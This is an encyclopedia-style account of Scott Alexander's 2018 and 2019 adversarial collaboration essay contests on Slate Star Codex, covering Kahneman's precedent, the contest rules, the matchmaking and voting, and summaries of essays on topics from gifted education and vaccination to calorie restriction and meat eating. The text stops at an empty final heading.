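# The Slate Star Codex adversarial collaboration contests of 2018 and 2019

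## What the contests asked for and how entries were judged

The Slate Star Codex adversarial collaboration contests were two essay competitions that the blogger Scott Alexander ran in 2018 and 2019. Alexander, an American psychiatrist writing under a pen name, used the blog for long posts on medicine, psychology, politics and philosophy, which hundreds of readers debated in the comments. For the contests, pairs of readers who disagreed about a question wrote an essay together on the evidence. Other readers then voted on who should get the prize money. The contests produced twelve essays, on topics including compulsory vaccination and the ethics of eating meat.

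An adversarial collaboration is joint work by people who disagree on a question, meant to settle or narrow the dispute. The opponents may change their minds and converge, or they may still disagree but write something fairer and better checked than either would have written alone. Alexander borrowed from this scientific practice, and his rules allowed both outcomes.

### Kahneman's method

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration as a replacement for the way academics usually argue, in which one side publishes a critique, the target replies, and the critic answers the reply. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he called this "angry science". He complained that critics refute the weakest argument in a caricature of their target's position and declare total victory, and that hardly anyone concedes a point.

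His best-known attempt at something better concerned an imaginary woman called Linda. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes the dispute from the start. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky had told people that Linda was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and that as a philosophy student she had cared deeply about discrimination. Most people then judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda can't be more likely to be both than to be a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky thought people made the mistake because they judged by resemblance, and Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller.

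Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, suspected that the word "and" caused the conjunction fallacy. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party means everyone in either group, and people might read "bank tellers and active feminists" the same way. Hertwig had asked students in Munich to estimate how many of 1,000 women like Linda fitted each description. Their average estimates were 132 for bank tellers and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists". When he changed the second description to "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", the average fell to 125 and the fallacy disappeared.

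Kahneman granted that "and" can be ambiguous, but did not believe it had misled his participants. The two men agreed on a test. Hertwig proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which he thought would rule out the party-invitation reading. He predicted that the fallacy would then disappear, while Kahneman predicted that it would persist. Barbara Mellers, a psychologist they both trusted, served as arbiter and collected the data. Separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted each description.

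| Experiment | "Bank tellers" | With "and" | With "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one unrelated filler item alongside | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2: no filler (Hertwig's proposal) | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3: five fillers, ranked first (Kahneman's proposal) | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first experiment supported Kahneman. Hertwig then suggested removing the filler item. As he predicted, the fallacy disappeared with "and are", while plain "and" still produced it. Kahneman then used more fillers than before, and the fallacy returned with "and are". None of the three had expected fillers to matter so much. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one factor, and Kahneman conceded that some conditions override judgment by resemblance. But they wrote separate discussions of what the results meant, and all three reported that the experiments had not resolved the disagreement.

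This led to an eight-point protocol for others to follow. Opponents should name in advance the results that would at least partly change their minds, and the arbiter should record them. Both sides should accept beforehand that the first study will settle nothing, and allow each other one more study. The arbiter keeps the data, limits the length of any separate discussions, and may publish with only one of the opponents if the other refuses to cooperate. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman had presented all this as new. They withdrew that claim in *Erratum* (2001) and apologised to Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke, who had done much the same in 1988.

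Kahneman expected even successful collaborations to change few minds. "People don't change their minds", he said in the Edge lecture, at least about anything that matters. But he found that opponents finished on friendlier terms than they started. He also described a collaboration without experiments, with the applied psychologist Gary Klein. Klein admired the expert intuition that Kahneman distrusted. After six or seven years they agreed on three conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. They became close friends but still differed in their basic beliefs.

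### The rules of 2018

The work with Klein is the nearest precedent for what Alexander proposed on 26 April 2018, in Slate Star Codex's *Call For Adversarial Collaborations*. Alexander also paired people who disagreed, but his participants were blog readers, mostly amateurs in the field they wrote about. They summarised existing research and ran no experiments. They had no arbiter. Participants didn't have to write down what evidence would change their minds, so a pair could work for months without finding the crux, the point on which their disagreement depended.

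Alexander strongly recommended that entries address a single factual question, such as "Does gun control save lives on net?" He considered "Guns – good or bad?" too vague and too moral. The question could still be large, and he said he would love to see an essay on the economist Bryan Caplan's case against education. He did not require a factual question, and two of the four finished essays in 2018 had titles beginning with "Should".

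Readers disagreed about whether that mattered. When Alexander introduced the essays on Slate Star Codex that September, one commenter wanted far narrower questions, such as how well one particular vaccine works against one disease, because two people can collect the papers on that and argue about them properly. Someone who had co-written the vaccination essay replied that when one narrow explanation is refuted, the opponent moves on to the next, and the discussion never reaches the core of the argument. Another commenter worried that on a narrow question one of the two collaborators would turn out to be wrong, and might quit or become difficult before admitting it. Alexander later came to favor narrow questions. In Slate Star Codex's *2019 Adversarial Collaboration Winners* (2020), he praised an essay on calorie restriction for its factual focus and thought that others had failed to the extent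 that they strayed from it.

The most demanding condition was the united-front rule, which required both authors to agree on one description of each study. In Alexander's example, Alice favours guns and Bob opposes them. They may not write that Alice thinks a study proves guns save lives, while Bob thinks it is wrong and prefers a different study. They might instead write that the study purports to show guns saving lives, that it seems accurate for rural areas, and that it may not apply elsewhere. This wording requires Alice to give up "proves" and Bob to stop calling the study wrong, and it is more informative than either original claim. But both can agree to it without changing their views on guns, and each can still believe that the study supports their side in the cases that matter.

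Kahneman advised the opposite. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Inside the Psychologist's Studio*, he called the idea that all authors of a paper should agree "nonsensical" and thought it made papers weaker. He wanted opponents to write one section together on what they agreed about and separate sections on the rest. Alexander's rule spares readers the bickering, but they can't tell whether both authors believe a given sentence or one merely tolerated it.

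The essay also needed a unified conclusion, but a pair could conclude that there was not enough evidence to be sure either way and that everyone should fall back on their priors, meaning whatever they believed before they looked. Alexander did not say what a pair should do if they could not agree even on that. A commenter, Joel Salomon, suggested that such teams publish separate accounts of how the collaboration had broken down. This was a sensible idea, because readers of a contest that publishes only finished essays see only the pairs who got along well enough to finish. Alexander did not add it to the rules in 2019 either.

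Scott Alexander pointed entrants to his "Much More Than You Wanted To Know" posts, a series of long evidence reviews, as a guide to length, tone and amount of research. Because entrants gave him permission to publish their work, he excluded topics on which they might reach a conclusion too taboo for him to publish. This presumably ruled out some of the most bitter disputes. Readers could still arrange collaborations on those topics in the comments, but they would win no prize and he would probably not post the results.

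Alexander mainly argued for the format by comparing it to a trial. Readers of a joint essay should get a balanced view of a thesis, just as a jury gets a balanced view of a suspect by hearing both a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Each author would make sure the essay included the best evidence for their own side, and would check the other's facts. They would argue in private, with no audience to impress. Alexander wrote that he did not know how far true adversarial collaborations were possible. People who disagree on the large issues might be unable to cooperate on a survey of a field at all, and he wanted to find out.

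In the first comment, a reader called RC-cola-and-a-moon-pie raised a problem with the trial analogy, worrying that essays by informed laypeople would lean towards whichever collaborator was the more thorough researcher and the more persuasive advocate. Salomon replied that this was very like a trial, where the jury decides which side has the better lawyer. RC-cola-and-a-moon-pie countered that lawyers have years of training and that courts require the parties to have a real stake in the outcome. Alexander agreed that the risk was real. He said his goals included learning when the format works and attracting enough attention that experts would take it up.

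Experts might cause other problems. Another commenter, Brad, had taken a course on death penalty law from a professer who supported the penalty and a litigator who fought it, and he doubted that they would have put some of their classroom concessions in writing. J Mann guessed that with amateurs, one side would leave out only slightly more facts than the other. That may be true, but it does less to answer the worry about persuasion, because the united-front rule hides any mismatch between collaborators. If Bob gives way on every study, the result reads as agreement, and with no arbiter, only Bob could have objected. RC-cola-and-a-moon-pie was still warning about mismatched pairs in December 2019, in a comment on Slate Star Codex's *2019 Adversarial Collaboration Entries*.

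### Finding an opponent

Participants found partners in the comment section. A reader posted a subject and an opinion on it in bold, someone with the opposite opinion replied offering to be the opposing partner, and the two continued by email. Alexander advised readers with many opinions to offer the one furthest from the blog's consensus, since that would attract the most opponents.

Finding a partner took a lot of negotiation. One reader, userfriendlyyy, offered to argue that a government job guarantee was a better safety net than a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. One respondent preferred the basic income. Another, Erusian, opposed both policies, and a third would have defended the existing system if they had had time. Two more argued about what "basic" means. Userfriendlyyy later returned to apologise, because something had come up at home.

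Most registered teams had submitted nothing by the July deadline. In Slate Star Codex's *Open Thread 106.5* (2018), Alexander extended the deadline by a month, to 22 August, and let new pairs enter without registering. He suggested that anyone looking for a teammate ask the people whose partners had abandoned them.

He called the first year's matchmaking chaotic and tightened it for the second. Under the rules in Slate Star Codex's *Adversarial Collaboration Contest 2019* (2019), a proposer gave a topic, a position and an email address, and anyone interested had to write privately. He said that the proposer might miss a public reply, and that it might scare off other candidates when it would be better to have several to choose from. He also said that he would cancel the contest if fewer than five teams signed up, because he expected many to drop out before submitting an essay.

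Seven teams had registered by the time of Slate Star Codex's *Adversarial Collaboration Update*, so the contest went ahead. Alexander opened one more round of matchmaking. As an experiment, he let only people whose usernames began with A to M propose topics, while those from N to Z could only accept them. He thought too many readers preferred proposing their own topics to accepting someone else's, which left proposals without takers. If the experiment worked, he would swap the letters the following year. People could get around the rule by registering a new name, and a reader who wanted to argue about online pornography did so as "AVal" and found a partner. Erusian also returned and reported that the basic income essay had got pretty far the year before, until the partner dropped out.

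### Votes and prizes

In the original call, Alexander promised $1,000 to the team he thought did the best work, provided at least five teams took part, and possibly $250 to an exceptional runner-up. By July he was willing to pay the $1,000 even if only three teams finished. The money came from readers who supported the blog through the subscription site Patreon.

In September, with four essays ready to publish, Alexander announced that readers would choose the winner in a poll. His own vote would equal 5% of the number of reader votes, or 50 votes if 1,000 people voted. John Buridan, who had written about Islam and democracy with Christian Flanery, was surprised. He said they had expected Alexander and a few people close to him to judge. Their essay was very long, and a conscientious voter would have to read perhaps 80 pages across the four entries. They feared that the prize would go to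 the best blog post rather than the best adversarial collaboration, and said they would have edited differently had they known. Another author was also surprised but cared more about appearing on the blog.

Alexander offered three remedies: asking people to vote only if they had read everything, raising his own vote to 10%, or giving two awards, one for his favourite and one for the readers'. Buridan and Flanery chose the two awards, which improved everyone's chances, and someone who had co-written the essay on transgender children agreed. Alexander revised the prizes again before paying them, and apologised for it in Slate Star Codex's *Adversarial Collaboration Contest Results*.

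Alexander never told voters what to reward. When a reader asked whether to vote for the best collaborative work or the most interesting essay, he said he was deliberately taking no position. The poll therefore measured which essay readers liked, for whatever reason, and is poor evidence on whether any two authors' views had moved closer together. Several commenters wanted to ask readers for their opinion on each question, and their confidence in it, before and after reading. Others objected that the contest was not a debate, that people can learn a great deal without switching sides, and that such a score would favour controversial topics. Even that survey would have measured changes in the readers' views rather than the authors'.

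In 2019 everyone knew about the poll from the start. Alexander's vote now added 10 percentage points to his favourite's total. He offered a prize fund of $1,000 if he held the contest at all, $2,500 if there were at least four eligible entries and $5,000 if there were at least ten. Eight teams finished, so the fund was $2,500. The winners would get between half and all of it, depending on how good he thought the other essays were.

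## The 2018 contest and its four essays

Four pairs finished an essay in 2018. The readers' clear favourite, on whether schools adequately serve advanced students, won $1,000. Alexander gave $500 to his own choice, on whether transgender children should transition, and $250 each to the essays on mandatory childhood vaccination and on Islam and liberal democracy. When he announced the prizes, he also published the pairs' accounts of how they had worked and what they now believed. He reported that almost no one had changed their mind on the overall issue, though a few had on smaller points, and that almost everyone had moderated their opinion at least a little.

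That summary rests on what seven of the eight authors told him afterwards. The contest rules had not asked anyone to record their confidence at the start, so the authors were recalling what they had thought months earlier. The post has no report from the eighth, the vaccine sceptic Mark Davis, although much of the argument about his essay concerned what he believed at the end.

### Advanced students

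The pseudonymous TracingWoodgrains had no credentials in education but had been a deeply frustrated student. He was confident that grouping students by ability and teaching each group at its level could put advanced students as many as four or five grade levels ahead of where they are now. He also thought that school seriously harmed many of them, and that teaching should borrow from game design. Michael Pershan, a maths teacher who had been happy at school, thought these views "absolutely naive". He considered game-based learning a fad and believed that clever children mostly turn out fine.

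They treated the project as research, sending each other whatever looked relevant and watching for disagreements as they read. Their shared document grew to about 150 pages of debate, annotated bibliographies and short memoirs of their own schooling. They also surveyed 21 educators about a bored first-grader who could do long division in his head, and found that most would try almost anything else before moving him up a level.

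Early on, Pershan wrote in an email that they had established how deeply they disagreed, and that he wanted them to figure things out together rather than tally whose beliefs had weakened. This made conceding a point less embarrassing, and it meant that neither of them was keeping track of how far he had moved.

TracingWoodgrains and Pershan agreed about nearly every study but disagreed about which studies mattered. In a comment under the essay, TracingWoodgrains wrote that they would agree completely on the facts, he would offer to write the passage, and Pershan would protest that he had focused on all the wrong things. TracingWoodgrains told a story of failing traditional schools and promising alternatives, and Pershan told the opposite story.

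The best example is Direct Instruction, a teaching programme from the 1960s that groups students by their current level and retests them often. Pershan mentioned it in passing as a warning, because it works but hardly anyone finds it attractive except in an emergency. TracingWoodgrains had never heard of it and was amazed. He looked into schools that used it, interviewed someone closely involved, and decided that people neglected it because it didn't match their idea of how children should learn. The finished essay, *[ACC Entry] Does The Education System Adequately Serve Advanced Students?*, includes both reactions. It cites an analysis of 328 studies that found average gains of 0.51 to 0.66 standard deviations in English and maths, which is large for education. It also quotes a historian who accepts that the programme works but would never send his own children to a school that used it.

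Their essay centred on a similar academic dispute about tracking, the practice of sorting students into separate classes by ability. The psychologist Bob Slavin pooled the existing studies and found no significant benefit, even for the top classes. Chen-Lin and James Kulik found that gifted students did benefit when the school also gave them a faster or richer curriculum. The two sides largely agreed about the data they had both analysed, but Slavin had left out studies of gifted programmes and the Kuliks had concentrated on them. They also disagreed about the burden of proof. Slavin thought tracking was undemocratic and wanted schools to drop it unless someone could show that it helped. James Kulik thought dropping it would be a mistake because it helped high achievers and hurt nobody.

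TracingWoodgrains and Pershan concluded that grouping does little unless the teaching changes too. Slavin himself admired the Joplin Plan, under which schools group children for reading regardless of age, retest and regroup them regularly, and teach each group differently. Its students gained two to three months on others over a year. The pair were more positive about letting individual students skip ahead if they want to and seem ready. They were pessimistic about teaching software, mainly because few people keep using it without a teacher and classmates. They also argued that schools aren't trying to maximise learning, since parents and politicians also expect them to promote equality and train workers.

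TracingWoodgrains changed his mind more than Pershan did. He had assumed that most advanced students were bored and miserable, and was surprised to find that in most studies they enjoyed school more than their classmates and had fewer mental health problems. He still thought schools served the unhappy ones badly. He also found that the evidence for ordinary tracking was weaker than he had expected, and that the schools that combined software with teachers were mostly mediocre. Pershan said the project had made him think much more about students who find a class too easy. Otherwise he felt it had confirmed his views about games and about how clever children turn out. He wrote that the two "still disagree deeply".

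There was some convergence, mostly on one side and mostly on secondary questions. It is hard to say how much of it came from having an opponent. TracingWoodgrains started out knowing almost nothing about the research on ability grouping, and he described much of his change as simply learning. He might have learned some of it by reading alone, but he credited Pershan with pointing him to the disappointing schools and said that arguing with someone had made him read more than he ever had on a subject he already cared about.

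Readers left 403 comments on the essay, more than twice as many as on any of the others. One commenter, a longtime high school teacher named Markus Stoor, praised it and noted that it confirmed more or less everything he already believed. Alexander thought it was excellent but unfocused, because it covered so many similar interventions that he had trouble keeping them apart.

### Transgender children

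One author, a_reader, opposed transition in childhood, whether social (a new name, pronouns and clothes) or medical (drugs that suppress puberty). Many children with gender dysphoria (distress about their sex) later stop feeling it, which researchers call desistance. a_reader thought desistance was a better outcome than lifelong hormones and surgery, and that transition might prevent it. The other author, flame7926, thought children should have whatever social options they wanted, and felt less strongly about puberty blockers. But flame7926 felt strongly that the essay should not present desistance as preferable, because that brought to mind attempts to convert gay and transgender people.

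Collaborators a_reader and flame7926 worked in a shared document divided by topic, each writing in a different colour. One would summarise a study and the other would add observations or contrary evidence. When they had finished collecting evidence, flame7926 asked whether a_reader had changed position, and a_reader said "not really". After a short discussion, they agreed to recommend neither for nor against transition.

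flame7926 and a_reader (2018), in *[ACC Entry] Should Transgender Children Transition?*, estimated that at least a quarter of diagnosed children desist, and probably around half or more. They found moderate evidence that social transition improves mental health, and almost none on whether it makes dysphoria last longer. On puberty blockers, they cited a study of 70 adolescents whose depressive symptoms fell over about three years. None of the 70 desisted, which they said might be because the drugs prevented it or because only the adolescents with the strongest dysphoria had taken them. They also reported that blockers reduce bone density. Alexander complained that they had treated the bone problems as trivial and ignored other side effects that commenters raised, though he considered this a major crux of the question. The British National Health Service has since commissioned a systematic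 review, which found evidence of very low certainty that hormonal treatment benefits these young people, according to *Time to hit pause on ‘pausing’ puberty in gender-dysphoric youth*, an opinion piece in The Hospitalist.

The authors deliberately left out another crux, whether desistance was the better outcome. In the comments on the results, flame7926 said they had avoided it because there was not much hope of agreeing. But whether a treatment that makes desistance less likely is harmful depends largely on the answer. Another commenter, Hoopyfreud, said that reading the essay was almost like reading two different essays based on the same material.

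The united-front rule also hid a smaller disagreement. The essay states flatly that there is no evidence yet that social transition affects whether dysphoria persists. When a reader cited a Dutch study that seemed to contradict this, a_reader admitted disliking the sentence too and suggested "no conclusive evidence". A_reader is not a native English speaker and had left most of the writing to flame7926.

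Both authors said their positions had not shifted much. But a_reader now better understood why parents agree to transition, and conceded that the evidence that blockers prevent desistance was only circumstantial. In turn, flame7926 now recognized that a sizable fraction of children do desist, and understood why parents might hope for it. They got on well, and each credited the other with doing more of the work. Another commenter, Jacobethan, pointed out that this pair, with the most heated topic, had divided it into separate parts and barely discussed the premises behind their differences, whereas Pershan and TracingWoodgrains, with the least heated topic, had kept returning to their premises.

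### Islam and liberal democracy

John Buridan thought it highly unlikely that Islam consistently opposed liberal democracy, but Christian Flanery thought that intrinsic parts of the religion worked against it. Buridan wanted to use political theory to answer the question, but Flanery persuaded him that surveying Islamic political thought would take far too long. They decided instead to describe how particular countries are governed. Each researched three countries and edited the other's drafts, and they argued over nearly every line of the introduction in long phone calls.

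They chose the United Arab Emirates, Tunisia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Iran and Lebanon. Lebanon did not meet their requirement that 70% of the population be Muslim, but they wanted it as an example of diversity. They left out Saudi Arabia and Pakistan because they did not feel they could do either country justice. Tunisia had established a robust democracy, Iran's clerics used elections to stay in power, and the other four fell somewhere between.

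From this, Buridan and Flanery, in *[ACC Entry] Are Islam And Liberal Democracy Compatible?*, concluded that their original proposition was true: a mainly Muslim group could form a liberal democratic ruling party within contemporary Islamic political thought. They admitted that this did not answer "the question behind the question", whether Islamic belief and practice hinder liberal democracy more often than not.

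Alexander called the result "a really complete answer to a really boring question". He thought most people who ask about Islam and democracy want to know whether Muslim countries are less likely to be democratic, and whether the religion is one of the reasons. He suspected that two people who must write a joint essay on something they can't agree on drift, without noticing, towards a related question that facts can settle. He compared them to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because it is easier to see there.

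He was right about the question, though perhaps not about when it changed. The proposition was easy to prove from the start, because the initial proposal already said only that something *could* happen, and one country like Tunisia is enough to show that. The choice of countries added to the problem, since the authors openly listed "tractable to discuss" among their criteria. A commenter called FoxLisk defended them by pointing out that plenty of people do believe Islam and democracy are literally incompatible, and want closed borders because of it. A single counterexample matters to those people. Another reader, Hazzard, had been fairly sure the two were incompatible and became slightly less sure after reading about Tunisia.

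Only Flanery moved towards his co-author's view. He became less confident in his original position and came to think liberal democracy achievable in Muslim countries under the right conditions, although he expected a fundamentalist element to remain. Buridan said he had changed his method but not his position. Both said that each had probably conceded too much in places, and that these compromises had made the work possible. They advised future pairs to compromise wherever they could.

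### Mandatory vaccination

Alexander worried about such trade-offs, but he raised the problem when discussing the vaccination essay. Davis, its sceptical author, was a naturopathic doctor, from an alternative medical profession with a history of distrusting vaccines. He believed that vaccines were a major cause of autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body, and that parents should have wide latitude to refuse them. Mark Webb, a clinical researcher with a doctorate in immunology, thought that a government could rightly make vaccination mandatory to achieve herd immunity, the level at which a disease dies out faster than it spreads.

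Unlike the other pairs, Davis and Webb reported agreeing at the outset on what would make them concede. Webb would give up mandates if herd immunity was possible without them, and Davis accepted the burden of proving that vaccines cause harm. Davis and Webb (2018), in *[ACC Entry] Should Childhood Vaccination Be Mandatory?*, soon found that Britain and Ireland, without compulsion, had higher vaccination rates than the United States, and Webb conceded.

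Autoimmunity took up most of their time. Davis sent a couple of articles suggesting a link. Webb sent back about a dozen that variously found a link, no effect or a protective effect, and pointed out that a review Davis had sent argued against Davis's position. A version of the theory that was harder to dismiss was that the vaccine might do no damage itself, but children might need to catch diseases such as measles for their immune systems to develop properly. Comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated American children can't test this, because where most people are vaccinated, the unvaccinated rarely catch measles either.

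Davis and Webb looked at the Amish, a religious farming community in the United States. About 85% of Amish children receive vaccinations, yet only 2–3% of the Amish farmers had asthma. Among the Hutterites, a closely related group who keep young children away from livestock, 15% had asthma. Dust from Amish barns also protected mice from an allergic response. Davis and Webb argued that even if modern children lack some useful exposure, it would be better to supply harmless bacteria than to bring back measles. They concluded that there was not enough evidence of harm to stop recommending vaccines, that mandates were probably unnecessary, and that parents who refused should not be penalised.

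Alexander was excited at first because a vaccine opponent seemed to have changed his mind. Then he read Webb's report that the evidence had not persuaded Davis, who had agreed only that the burden of proof was his and that he hadn't met it. According to the slightly more encouraging introduction that the pair sent with their essay, Davis became more convinced that widespread childhood vaccination served public health, and Webb came to think policy should reflect some humility about the unknown. Davis may well have shifted his view of the benefits of vaccines while keeping his belief about autoimmunity.

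Alexander also wondered whether Webb had left the comparison with other countries unchallenged in return for Davis's generosity, but said he did not know. Webb, commenting as sclmlw, denied it. He had conceded on mandates very early, and Davis had conceded on autoimmunity at the last minute.

That makes a direct swap unlikely, but Webb and Davis did bargain over the text. Webb said that Davis objected whenever Webb tried to add a strong statement about the evidence, and that Davis accepted the final wording on condition that individuals could still disagree with the public consensus. In a comment under the essay, Webb called the weak language his biggest regret, but he was fairly certain that without it the contest would have had three entries instead of four.

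Webb kept his word when he conceded on mandates, but the concession rested on a poor test. As Alexander objected, other countries may have high vaccination rates because of their culture or health systems, and the same policy might fail in America. The essay even reports that California's rates rose above the herd immunity threshold after the state abolished personal and religious exemptions. Robert Jones, a commenter, thought the essay had avoided the real question of whether mandates raise vaccination rates.

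The essay also made Alexander doubt that the format suited pseudoscience. He had hoped it might, because debunkers would have to answer the strongest arguments and not just mock the weak ones. He now feared that it would make fringe theories look respectable. If a believer and a sceptic wrote about Bigfoot, the sceptic might win almost every point but make a few polite compromises. An essay that came out 90% against Bigfoot would still leave a 10% chance that it exists, which is more than most readers gave it before.

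A reader called bcg replied that pseudoscience was where adversarial collaboration was supposed to work best, and that good arguments for Bigfoot ought to make people believe in it more. Webb added that if nobody debates a fringe view in public, people will discuss it in private with no informed opponent present. Both points are fair, but they concern arguments, while Alexander was worried about politeness. Webb had admitted to softening the text to keep his collaborator on board, and a commenter called False noticed, accusing the essay of going out of its way to "coddle the weaker position".

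### Advice from the authors and complaints from readers

Webb had the most detailed suggestions for another contest. He thought collaborators should begin their essay with one or two specific claims and what would make them give those claims up, then say at the end whether those conditions had been met. Where possible, a neutral third member should send back unreasonable conditions and insist on stronger language when one side has lost on the evidence. This is close to the protocol that Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman published in 2001. Webb's own essay might have benefited from an arbiter, who could have asked whether Britain and Ireland were a fair test for America. Webb also wanted authors to choose their own titles, because the assigned ones had steered readers towards debates that the authors had moved past. Buridan suggested in the comments that pairs might write a dialogue between stand-in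 characters, since having to present a unified view had sometimes made people too courteous to state their position strongly.

The authors agreed that the work takes a lot of time. TracingWoodgrains recommended setting aside 50 to 100 hours. Webb and Davis passed drafts back and forth, and each round took at least two weeks. A_reader advised pairs to choose a subject that interests them but isn't among their main values. This probably helps them finish, but it also rules out many of the disputes in which a change of mind would be most impressive.

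One of the vaccination authors also replied on Slate Star Codex to readers who wanted narrower questions, saying that the broad ones are the ones people care about. Someone who wonders about the minimum wage wants to know whether it reduces poverty and whether another policy would do better, and has little interest in how it affects restaurant workers under particular circumstances. A French reader agreed, saying that most people would find the effectiveness of one vaccine against one disease as boring as watching paint dry. Pershan thought some subjects could not be narrowed so easily, because you can't say whether schools harm their best students until you have decided what schools are for.

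After the results, a reader called Jack V said he was impressed by the research but still thought many of the questions were hard to answer even tentatively. He felt he got more out of the authors' accounts of working together than out of the essays.

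## The 2019 contest and its eight essays

Liberman and Reese's *[ACC] Does Calorie Restriction Slow Aging?* narrowly won the 2019 contest with 26.9% of the vote, ahead of David G and Froolow's *[ACC] Is Eating Meat A Net Harm?* with 26.2%. Alexander's own vote was worth 10 percentage points and may have decided the winner, but he did not say in his announcement how he had used it. He gave $1,300 of the $2,500 prize money to the winners and $1,200 to the runners-up.

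### Calorie restriction

Adrian Liberman and Calvin Reese were pseudonyms. Liberman, a doctoral student in biology who had worked at the US National Institute on Aging, thought that deliberately eating less would bring most people tiny benefits and real risks. Reese, a writer with a biology degree who practised intermittent fasting, believed the average person could live significantly longer by eating moderately less. These positions are not quite opposites, since Reese's is mainly about whether eating less works and Liberman's mainly about whether it is worth the trouble.

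Researchers have tested calorie restriction on animals for about a century, usually by giving one group all the vitamins and protein it needs but less energy than a comparison group. Liberman and Reese pointed out that the result depends on what the comparison group eats. In some experiments, the comparison animals eat as much as they want, and many get fat. If the restricted animals outlive them, that may show only that overeating is harmful. In other experiments, the comparison animals eat what the essay calls a normative diet, which is balanced and keeps them from becoming obese. Only these experiments can show whether an animal that already eats sensibly would live longer if it ate less.

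The distinction helps to explain why two American studies of rhesus monkeys disagreed. Both cut the monkeys' food by 30%. At the University of Wisconsin, where the comparison monkeys ate freely, 37% of them had died of age-related causes, compared with 13% of the restricted monkeys. At the National Institute on Aging, where the comparison monkeys ate a standard diet designed to prevent obesity, the restricted monkeys survived no better. The authors considered the comparison monkeys' diets the most important difference between the studies, but noted that the National Institute on Aging study had only 86 monkeys and might have missed a real effect. They also distrusted Wisconsin's separate count of age-related deaths, because ageing makes an animal more likely to die of almost anything.

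Eating less does seem to lengthen life in mice. In a 1986 study, mice on a normative diet lived 20% longer than mice fed freely, and eating 40% less than that diet added another 30%. The collaborators acknowledged that the evidence from monkeys probably pointed the other way, but they gave more weight to the results from other animals.

The human evidence was worse. In Western populations, death rates are lowest at a body mass index (a measure of weight relative to height) of about 25, which is well above underweight. Okinawans traditionally ate little and lived long, but they were also small and may have had helpful genes. In the Minnesota Starvation Experiment of the 1940s, 32 men lived on a restricted diet for six months. They became weak, cold, preoccupied with food and uninterested in sex, and several later developed eating disorders.

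Liberman and Reese concluded that the evidence weakly supports a modest effect. They wrote that someone who ate 20–30% less than a normative diet might live 10–20% longer, but they advised against trying it. For a person who would otherwise live to 80, that is 8 to 16 extra years, which is more than a modest effect and more than the tiny benefit Liberman had expected. Most of the factual conclusions matched Reese's view, while the recommendation matched Liberman's. Neither said in the essay how much his opinion had changed.

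They had left out CALERIE, a trial of calorie restriction in people, because they thought it was too short and the participants hadn't kept to the diet. In 2023 Reem Waziry, Daniel Belsky and colleagues reported in Nature Aging that two years of restriction in CALERIE had slowed one DNA-based measure of ageing by 2–3%, but had no significant effect on two others.

The winning essay also bent the united-front rule. It stated its authors' opposing positions at the start. It later said that Liberman conceded a joint analysis of the two monkey studies only "under protest", because it mixed the two kinds of comparison. That analysis had found that restriction reduced deaths. The essay presented another idea as Reese's alone and unsupported by evidence: that most people with a body mass index below 25 are malnourished. Robert Jones, who had also criticised the vaccination essay, objected on Slate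 Star Codex that this group included everyone of healthy weight.

### Eating meat

David G, who ate meat, and Froolow, a vegetarian, built a spreadsheet that put a dollar value on the effects of one person eating meat for a year. They assumed that if people stopped eating meat, farm animals would never be born, rather than live better lives. The main question was therefore whether life on a factory farm is better or worse than no life at all.

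They first estimated which animals are conscious, based on their brains and behaviour. They were confident that cows, pigs and sheep are, thought fish probably are not, and gave chickens a 75% chance. They also gave each species a moral weight, counting a chicken's suffering 10% as much as a human's and a pig's 80% as much.

To estimate quality of life, the collaborators asked themselves how many days of their own lives they would trade for a day as each animal. Ten days as a factory-farmed cow seemed worth one human day. They would give up one day of life to avoid a day as a pig, and two to avoid a day as a chicken.

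David G and Froolow next adjusted for habituation, the tendency to get used to one's circumstances. They cited a 1978 study in which lottery winners and paraplegics reported similar levels of happiness. They assumed that habituation cancels 70% of the difference from normal happiness for cows, 60% for pigs and 50% for chickens. This adjustment made pigs' lives slightly better than not existing, while chickens' lives remained worse.

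Finally, they added the effects on people. Among Seventh-day Adventists, a Christian denomination in which some churches forbid meat, vegetarians lived about 3.6 years longer, and the model used three years. For the environment, they guessed that a world without meat farming could support 2.5% more people or give those already here a correspondingly better life. Vegetarian food saved about $11 a week, but they also counted the lost pleasure of eating meat, which they valued at $3,000 a year at first and less as the new vegetarian got used to the diet.

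| One person's meat eating for a year | Value |
|---|---|
| Cows, pigs and sheep | +$755 |
| Chickens | −$5,913 |
| Environment | −$1,166 |
| The meat eater's own health | −$3,336 |
| Money and enjoyment | +$162 |
| Total | −$9,498 |

Giving up only chicken would remove most of the harm, because the average American eats about 33 chickens a year but less than a third of a pig and less than a tenth of a cow. Most of the remaining harm is to health, and that estimate is shaky. In the comments, Froolow called the Adventist studies the best of "a very bad and confusing bunch", and another reader pointed out that people willing to give up meat may have chosen the vegetarian churches.

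This base case relied mainly on David G's beliefs, because most people eat meat and the pair wanted to represent a typical person. When Froolow entered his own assumptions, the harm to others came to about $250,000 a year, roughly 40 times as much as in the base case. The difference came from the pair's cruxes. Froolow was more confident that chickens are conscious, gave animal suffering far more weight and doubted that animals get used to factory farms. Both signed the same conclusion despite these disagreements.

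David G and Froolow rated eating meat on a scale from −10 to 10, where negative numbers mean that it does harm. They said they had started at "a confident -5" and a "highly uncertain 2" and ended up agreeing on −3. That is the clearest report of convergence in either contest, although it seems they chose the starting numbers afterwards. David G ate much less beef and chicken and replaced some of it with salmon. Froolow had found less harm than he expected, but he was now surer that eating meat does some harm under almost any reasonable assumptions. He expected to become more militant about his vegetarianism.

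### A weak opponent?

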